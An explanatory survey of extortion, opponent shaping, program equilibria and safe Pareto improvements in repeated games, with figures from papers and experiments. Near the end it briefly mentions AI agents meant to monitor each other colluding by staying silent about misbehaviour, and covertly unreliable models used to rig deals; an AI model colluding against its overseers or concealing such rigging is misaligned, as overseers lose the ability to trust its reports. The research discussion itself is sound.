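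If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, each can use the kind that fixes the other's payoff. In an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), Press described this as an enforceable treaty. Each player sets the other's average payoff to 3. A player who notices its payoff falling may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, then restore it. Breaking the treaty gains a player nothing, because the other player controls its payoff. As with Armstrong's rule for dividing the gains, keeping the treaty doesn't directly raise a player's own payoff, so the treaty depends on the prospect of retaliation.

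### Winning matches and losing tournaments

Extortion fails when both players try it. If Row also demands three times Column's surplus, both demands can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so each player averages 1. Neither strategy cooperates after mutual defection, so once both players defect in the same round, they defect in every later round. Tit for tat also holds an extortioner to an average of 1, because it equalizes the players' payoffs, and the extortioner's strategy allows equal payoffs only at 1 each (own calculations).

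An extortioner can therefore win every match and still do badly overall. Suppose a factor-3 extortioner, tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator each play a long match against every entrant, including a copy of themselves (own calculations):

| | Against extortioner | Against tit for tat | Against cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
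| Cooperator | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 2.64 |

The extortioner never scores less than its opponent in a match, but it finishes last overall. The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found a similar result when they entered zero-determinant strategies in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. According to Dyson's reply in the same discussion, their extortionate strategy won many matches but had a low total score, while their "generous" one lost matches but had a high total score.

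*Generous* zero-determinant strategies use the payoff for mutual cooperation as their baseline, instead of the payoff for mutual defection. If cooperation breaks down and both players get less than 3, the generous player takes the larger share of the loss. If the opponent always cooperates, both get 3.

Commenting on Press and Dyson's result, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that extortion is self-defeating in a population. They pointed out that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent is one individual that adapts, whereas evolution happens to populations. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and then get only the mutual-defection payoff. The mathematician Mike Shulman complained in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2012) that people were hyping and misinterpreting the result.

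Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations. They made an exception for players that can recognise an opponent's type and treat their own kind differently, which *The Art of War* also describes. An extortioner with this ability could cooperate with other extortioners and extort everyone else, much as Funk-tunul's descendants did. But Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be brief, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

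In theory, extortion can still succeed under special conditions. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) summarizes this work as showing that extortioners must either stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents do. Generous strategies, by contrast, evolve under a wide range of conditions.

### Experiments with people

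Hilbe and colleagues then tested both kinds of strategy on people. Sixty volunteers from a first-year biology course at two German universities each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers didn't tell the volunteers how many rounds there would be, or whether the opponent was a person or a machine. The payoffs were those of the running dilemma, at 10 euro cents a point. The strong extortioner used a factor of 3, as in Press and Dyson's example, and the mild one used 1.5. In the table, payoffs are in points per round, and the last column shows what the program would average in a long game against someone who always cooperated (own conversions and calculations).

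| Program | Volunteers | Program's average payoff | Against full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 2.35 | 3 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 2.37 | 3 |

The extortioners earned more than the people they played against, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds with extortioners and in 67.7 percent with generous programs, even though both gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With extortioners it rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 percent, and that increase wasn't statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated.

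A volunteer who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program about 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpreted withholding cooperation as punishment. The program lost about 2.6 times as much as the volunteer, which is close to typical ratios in experiments where people can pay to punish each other, and to the factor of 3 built into the program.

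The volunteers may not have meant to punish extortion, which is hard to see from any single move. They cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected. Because an extortioner defects often, this habit alone would lead people to cooperate less with it. However, more than half of the volunteers said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

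*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported the opposite result under different conditions. Wang and colleagues had 256 students in China play against the strong extortionate and strong generous programs from the earlier experiment. Half of the students played at least 60 rounds and the others at least 500. Wang and colleagues told half of each group that they were facing a fixed computer program, and the rest only that they had a fixed opponent.

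Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones only when students played 500 rounds and knew they were facing a program. In those games, extortioners averaged 2.94 points a round and generous programs 2.26. Students cooperated at about the same rate with both, 68 percent of the time with extortioners and 65 percent with generous programs, but their cooperation with extortioners rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. When students knew they were facing a program but played only 60 rounds, the payoffs of the two kinds of program didn't differ significantly. When students didn't know this, generous programs earned more at both lengths, and cooperation with extortioners fell over the 500-round games.

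Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference from the earlier experiment. People need many rounds to learn how an opponent with random moves responds to them, and they are less likely to demand fairness from a machine than from a person. But telling people that they face a fixed program also tells them that refusing can't improve its terms, as with Press and Dyson's extortioner who sets a strategy and then leaves. That alone would give someone who cared only about money no reason to refuse. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the weaker demand for fairness. Wang and colleagues left open whether people would respond in the same way to a human opponent with a fixed strategy.

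The extortioners' success was also modest. Their average of 2.94 was slightly below the 3 that each player gets from full mutual cooperation. They did better only late in the game, averaging 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. The generous program was easy to beat because it is designed to absorb most of the loss whenever people defect. Neither experiment tested tit for tat.

In other experiments, people tried to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, they made cooperation break down.

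Unequal power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, powerful players who cooperated less than their partners earned 27.1 cents, while other powerful players earned 22.1. The partners of the extortionate players earned only 16.1. Outside rewards can have a similar effect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that partners had trouble disciplining extortioners who could earn a bonus by being more competitive.

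### Programs that shape their opponents' learning

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in programs that learn by trial and error. A *naive learner* changes its strategy after each game in whatever direction would have raised its payoff, and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners usually end up defecting. *Opponent shaping* means playing so that the other player learns a strategy that benefits the shaper. Like extortion, it relies on an opponent that adapts to its incentives without considering why it faces them.

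LOLA, an early method from 2018, accounts for how its own play will affect its opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in a game of Chicken where each driver loses 100 in a crash and gains 1 by driving straight past someone who swerves. LOLA gained 0.94 on average against a naive learner but lost 85.96 against another LOLA agent, because each drove straight to try to train the other to swerve.

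Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats a series of games as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a strategy for the next game. It therefore learns how its choices affect the opponent over many of the opponent's learning steps. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14.

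The naive learner therefore did worse than it would have under mutual defection. No fixed extortioner could do this to an opponent playing its best reply. M-FOS first played tit for tat until its opponent was cooperative enough, then alternated between extortion and plain defection, so the naive learner was always still adjusting to the last change. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with an opponent that foresaw M-FOS's next strategy and played a best reply, M-FOS averaged −0.71 and learned something close to zero-determinant extortion.

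Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each, which is almost full cooperation, and mostly played tit for tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against only naive learners, then gradually had it play more M-FOS agents. Without such a schedule, what the agents learn depends heavily on their starting strategies.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without such a schedule. Their agents are small neural networks that remember every round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and its victim −1. Within a game, an agent adjusts to its opponent's moves so far. Between games, training changes the network itself. Half of each agent's training games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple players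 that responded only to the last round, with probabilities drawn at random.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random players. It learned to work out each opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent still adapted within each game and so cooperated on unfair terms.
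3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each one's play gave the other a reason to cooperate more, both within games and between them, and the two moved towards full cooperation.

Two fixed extortioners would have ended up defecting against each other. These agents avoid that because each also adapts to the incentives the other creates, and neither is committed to its terms. In the second step, only the extortioner could still change its network. The agent that adapted quickly within each game lost to the one that had learned slowly over many games, which fits the earlier finding that extortioners need to change more slowly than their opponents.

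The cooperation depended on including random players in training and on not telling the agents what kind of opponent they faced. When Weis and colleagues removed the random players, the agents had no need to learn to adapt to different opponents, and they ended up defecting. They also defected when they received a description of their opponent at the start of each game, because they no longer had to work out its type from its play. With the description, they could treat other learners differently from random players from the first round.

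The results also depended on which of two learning methods Weis and colleagues used, a standard one or a new one based on predicting how the game will continue. Both led to cooperation with the mixed training. But when they trained ready-made extortioners against each other, as in the third step, some pairs using the standard method cooperated at first and then went back to defecting. The standard method also produced more effective extortioners in the second step. They averaged about 1.25 against the frozen agent, more than the 1 they would have got from mutual cooperation, while those using the new method averaged about 0.9.

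Differences in learning speed can also promote cooperation in larger groups. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) models a population of agents that play repeated games in pairs and gradually adjust their strategies to raise their payoffs. Variation in the agents' learning speeds can determine whether the population settles into constant defection or stable, nearly full cooperation.

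## Whether mutual knowledge removes the vulnerability

The learning agents that Weis and colleagues trained stopped cooperating once they had a description of their opponent. For a single game between players that understand each other completely, a simple argument says that knowledge should have the opposite effect and put an end to rigging:

1. Each player reasons as the other does, and both know this.
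2. Each can therefore foresee that the other would refuse a rigged offer.
3. A refused rig leaves the rigger with 1, while honest cooperation brings 3, so neither player rigs.
4. With no rigs on offer, both players cooperate fully and get 3.

The third step follows from the second, as long as the rigger can still change its offer. The second step is weak because knowing how someone reasons lets you work out whether they would refuse, but it doesn't make them refuse. Suppose both players accept anything better than 1 and both know it. Each then correctly predicts that the other would accept a *q* of 0.34, and the better they understand each other, the safer it is to make that offer.

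Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied a stronger kind of mutual knowledge, in which players believe in each other's rationality and would still believe in it if they themselves chose differently. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, describes two tests that Halpern and Pass derived from this assumption. The first rules out an action only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action. In the running dilemma this rules out nothing, since cooperating may bring 3 and defecting may bring only 1. The second requires an outcome to give each player at least what that player could guarantee itself, which here is 1. Full cooperation passes this test, but so does an accepted rig at 0.5, which gives the responder 1.5 and the rigger 4 (own calculations, applying the test to average payoffs).

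Fourny proved that in symmetric games the superrational outcome always passes both tests. Other outcomes can pass too, so the second premise requires players who are disposed to refuse, as well as rationality that everyone can count on.

### Exact copies

Mutual knowledge does remove the vulnerability for exact copies in a symmetric game, if neither copy can tell which player it is. If one adopts a rigged strategy, so does the other, and each gets a payoff of only 1. A copy that takes this link into account cooperates without having to consider whether the other would refuse a rigged strategy, because it cannot plan for one copy to exploit the other.

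The copy does have to take the link into account, and causal decision theory ignores it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, contrast causal decision theory with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome and therefore recommends that the copy cooperate. They argue that the question matters more for software than for people because different users may send copies of the same program to act for them. They think the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that cooperates with its copy.

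Matching choices can also lower the copies' payoffs. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, two copies with separate coins can average at most 3.08 each. If a shared coin determined which copy defects and which cooperates, the average would rise to 3.5 (own calculations). But a signal that lets copies play different parts can also be used to give one of them the worse part every time.

### One text, two positions

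A program can be an exact copy of its opponent and still take part in a rig, provided that it knows which player it is. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a general template from which such a program can be built. For a rig of *q* = 1/2 in the running dilemma, both players submit a text with these instructions:

1. If the other player's text differs from this one, defect.
2. Otherwise, if this program is playing as Row, cooperate.
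3. Otherwise, cooperate with probability 1/2.

The texts match, so Row cooperates for certain and Column tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. If either player submits any other text, the other player's program defects and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium (own calculations).

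In this equilibrium, Row can't escape by submitting a program that insists on full cooperation, because Column's program defects against any program whose text doesn't match. That strict policy worked against a strategic rigger because the rigger would have raised its offer in response.

Using a single text for both players also avoids infinitely long programs, which would result if Row's program had to contain Column's in full and vice versa. Instead, the template has each program compare the other's file with its own and look up which player it is acting for.

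Tennenholtz used the template to prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. The players must be able to produce the outcome by randomizing independently, and it must give each player at least their minimum, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. If all the texts match, each program plays its part in the outcome. If one player deviates, the others' programs hold that player to the minimum. In the running dilemma the minimum is 1, so the theorem covers every rig down to *q* = 1/3.

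Oesterheld gave Filan a similar example, in which one player cooperates 60 percent of the time and the other always cooperates. But he said no equilibrium can have one player always cooperating and the other always defecting, because the cooperator would do better by defecting.

The conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues allow more outcomes than Tennenholtz's model, because their players can make a random draw together. In one of their examples, two players each get 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the players randomize separately with the same odds, they can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way (own calculation). If a joint draw that neither can bias decides which one fights and which gives way, they average 5 each. Rigs don't need a joint draw, so full transparency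 was already enough to make them stable in Tennenholtz's model.

### Choosing among equilibria

The folk theorems leave the players with a choice between texts. Suppose there are three, which favour Row, treat the players equally or favour Column. The two unequal texts rig the game at 0.5 (Row's payoff first, own calculations):

| | Column submits the text favouring Row | Column submits the equal text | Column submits the text favouring Column |
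|---|---|---|---|
| **Row submits the text favouring Row** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits the equal text** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits the text favouring Column** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 4 |

All three matching pairs are equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Row does better submitting the text that favours it than the equal text if it thinks Column is more than two-thirds as likely to submit the Row-favouring text as the equal one (own calculation). If each player is too hopeful about the other, both get 1.

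Reasoning alike doesn't prevent this. If two players both follow the rule "submit the text that is best for me", they will submit different texts, because "me" refers to a different player in each case. A shared rule would help if it gave the same answer whichever player applied it. In the running dilemma, "treat both players equally" is an obvious candidate. But it doesn't settle the choice between boxing and ballet, and players may follow different impartial rules, such as Nash's and Gauthier's.

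The first premise also fails when only one side can predict the other. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that when businesses use algorithms against each other today, usually at most one side can read the other's. An auctioneer publishes the rule for choosing a winner, while the bidders keep their methods private. Owners of trading programs hide their code because one trader's gain is mostly another's loss. Whoever publishes a rule acts as a leader and can offer rigged terms without predicting any particular follower.

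Being predicted can also make a player more generous, as in a trust game described by Conitzer and Oesterheld. The first player may send $10, which triples on the way, and the second may send some of the $30 back. Normally the second player would keep all the money. But the second player might be a simulation that the first is running to decide whether to send real money, and in that case it wants to show that it would return a good share.

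How generous the second player should be depends on how likely it is to be a simulation, and even complete knowledge of the first player's plan doesn't settle that. Suppose the first player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run one simulation before the real game. Some philosophers say that when the second player is about to act, it should assign a probability of 1/2 to there being no simulation, because that was the chance before the toss. Others say 1/3, because if there is a simulation, the second player faces the decision twice, once in the simulation and once in the real game.

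### Players that are similar but not identical

Most real players are neither copies of each other nor fully readable. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are. The simplest policy cooperates if the number is no higher than a set threshold and otherwise defects.

In the paper's first example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the first player cooperates a quarter of the time and the second player cooperates half the time. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate.

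Suppose one player lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9 so that it can defect occasionally. It will defect 20 percent of the time, because its standard is stricter and the gap between the players has grown. The larger gap also makes the other player defect 10 percent of the time. In the paper's dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. The player therefore gains 0.2 and loses 0.3 by lowering its threshold (own calculation), so neither player does it, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

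In the running dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, compared with 4 in the paper's game, and the same measure is too weak to sustain full cooperation. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.75 cooperates half the time, while the other still cooperates three-quarters of the time. The first player's payoff rises from 3 to 3.125, and the other's falls to 1.875. In the most cooperative equilibrium, both thresholds are two-thirds, and each player cooperates two-thirds of the time and gets 2.56. If the measure counted the gap between the thresholds twice, full cooperation would be an equilibrium again (own calculations). Whether similarity protects players from small rigs depends on how sensitive the measure is relative to the temptation to defect.

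A badly chosen measure of difference can even support a rig. The paper proves its own folk theorem, under which any outcome better for each player than the worst the other could impose is an equilibrium for some measure. In one example, the responder always cooperates and the rigger cooperates two-thirds of the time. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone defector gets 3, so the responder gets 1.33 and the rigger 2.33 (own calculation). The measured difference is 0 when the responder's policy meets the rigger's and 1 when it meets its own copy.

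Few people would mean that by similarity, and the paper shows that more natural measures rule out such deals in some games. The measure must treat the players alike and rate no policy as more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy. A player must also be able to look as different as possible from the other while playing whatever it likes. The game must be symmetric, and each action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both. The idea of the proof is that a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

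The theorem covers the simpler dilemma in which each player either keeps 1 point or gives the other 3, but not the running dilemma, where the gain from switching to defection depends on the other player's move. A player who switches gains 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator (own calculation).

The paper also reports an experiment on whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. Each player's action is a complicated mathematical function, and the closer the function is to a target, the more the player cooperates. Each player gets −1 under full cooperation and −5 under mutual defection. When the networks started from random settings and took turns learning a best reply to each other, they ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs.

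In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. After this practice, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they lost much of that cooperation once they began training against each other. In 26 runs, they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The theorem would suggest such a small difference, since this game meets its condition of fixed effects.

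### Improvements that need no agreement on fairness

Players who can't be relied on to choose compatible demands can still try to make a clash less damaging. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever those strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea for people who send representatives to play a game and can't put probabilities on what the representatives will do. Two parties heading for war over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This avoids the destruction of a war, and the parties don't need to agree on who deserves the land.

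DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, adapted the idea to players who do have probabilities in mind. In their example, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing.

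Each person expects the other to send a program that accepts the opponent's slot if the opponent's code is simply "always my slot", and otherwise holds out for its own. The best response is to send "always my slot". Both people do this, so they don't meet. The optimistic argument therefore also fails because, although the programs could read each other's code perfectly, the people had to choose them based on beliefs about each other that turned out to be wrong.

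DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is to wrap each person's original program in one that can *renegotiate*:

1. Check whether the other program can renegotiate too.
2. If so, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If both wrappers name the same improvement on that outcome, play the improvement.
4. If they don't, play what the original program would have played.

If both wrappers replace a failed meeting with the third slot, each person gets 1 instead of nothing.

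DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, each player will prefer some renegotiating program to one that never renegotiates. This addresses the worry that being willing to renegotiate weakens a player's bargaining position. The assumptions are that players choose renegotiation when they expect it not to affect their payoff, and that they are certain nobody will punish them for it. An opponent punishes renegotiation if it treats a renegotiating program worse than the original program it wraps, even though the two would behave identically towards that opponent.

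The players still have to name the same improvement, which brings back the problem of choosing among equilibria. A second theorem partly solves this problem. Under similar assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, however aggressively the players bargain. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are the first two slots, and each player gets 1 from the one it likes less. The theorem therefore guarantees each player 1, which they can get from the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that this guarantee can't be strengthened, because there are always beliefs under which the players fail to improve on it.

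### What renegotiation does to a rig

In the running dilemma, the same theorem guarantees nothing useful. One efficient outcome gives one player 5 and the other 0, so the lowest efficient payoff is 0. Counting only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as mutual defection raises the minimum to 1, but each player already gets 1 when a deal fails (own calculations).

Renegotiation also doesn't help a responder that has accepted a rig. Every accepted rig is on the Pareto frontier, so no change can help the responder without hurting the rigger. A safe Pareto improvement can help only when the deal fails, either because Row refuses or because both players rig.

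Better terms after a failed deal would nevertheless change what Row is willing to accept. Suppose both programs agree that a failed deal should give each player some amount between 1 and 3, and Row knows this. Row then accepts a rig only if it pays more than that amount. The table shows the limit that this sets on a rigger (own calculations):

| Each player's payoff after a failed deal | Lowest *q* that Row accepts | Row gets at that limit | Column gets at that limit |
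|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If a failed deal led to full cooperation, Column would gain nothing by rigging. But a Column that expects Row to give in has no reason to make refusal so good for Row. It would rather name a much smaller improvement, or one that favours itself. If Row's program names a different improvement, both players get a payoff of 1.

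DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans, claims that these improvements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. In the running dilemma, that holds only if Row keeps bargaining as though a refusal still left it with 1. If Row refuses more often because a refusal now leaves it with more, bargaining power shifts towards Row, and Column has a reason to object.

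Graded refusal also has to change if the players can renegotiate. Without renegotiation, Row can accept a rig at 0.5 just under two-thirds of the time and average 1.33. If renegotiation gives each player 2 after a failed deal, the same acceptance rate gives the rigger 3.33, so rigging becomes profitable. Row therefore has to accept less than half the time. It then averages 1.75, because its refusals waste less, and the rigger still gets no more than 3 (own calculations). With this lower acceptance rate, the two remedies work better together than graded refusal does alone.

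Neither remedy can do much about a player that has already made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni lists this as one of the main risks, along with the possibility that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will weaken others' reasons to agree to an improvement. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The renegotiation results don't cover such cases. They assume that each program can read the other's code exactly and recognise a renegotiating program by its form. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to later work.

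### Contests between readable programs

People have held tournaments for programs that can read each other, but what is known of them gives little evidence about rigging. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled one that Alex Mennen ran on LessWrong, and Filan described a later one that he had entered on the prediction-market site Manifold. Many entries in both made simple checks of the opponent's text. Neither man mentioned an entry that offered to cooperate with a probability below 1, so their accounts don't show how one would have fared.

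The rules of the Manifold contest discouraged subtlety. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, and the organisers disqualified any that ran for too long. Some people wrote fairly clever programs within these limits, but Filan thought a simple check of the text was better than nothing for everyone else.

He realised only afterwards that there was a better way to play. Each person could enter three programs, and there was a betting market on the winner. An entrant could have submitted one serious program and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else, then bet on the serious one. The helpers would have raised its score by giving up their own chances of winning, and their author would have been happy with this one-sided arrangement because the author would have collected the winnings.

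Duclaux and colleagues provided more systematic evidence with simulations that varied how much programs could learn about each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a set of probabilities about which program it was facing. At one extreme the probabilities identified the opponent exactly, and at the other they were the same for every opponent. As transparency increased, the equilibria could sustain more cooperation. Cooperation also became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which programs with higher payoffs spread.

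Those programs always choose a definite action, so none of them can offer a rigged deal, and the result doesn't show whether transparency would still help if they could. The researchers were also worried about cooperation, because their dilemma represents AI agents that are supposed to check on one another, and mutual cooperation means keeping quiet about each other's misbehaviour.

Language models could make program games much easier to set up. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that people might write prompts as their programs, for the models to interpret. A player could state a rig openly in the prompt, but could also write a prompt for full cooperation and give it to a model that follows it only 99 times in 100. An opponent who read the second prompt would expect a payoff of 3 but get 2.97 on average, and couldn't tell from the text whether the player had chosen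 an unreliable model on purpose.
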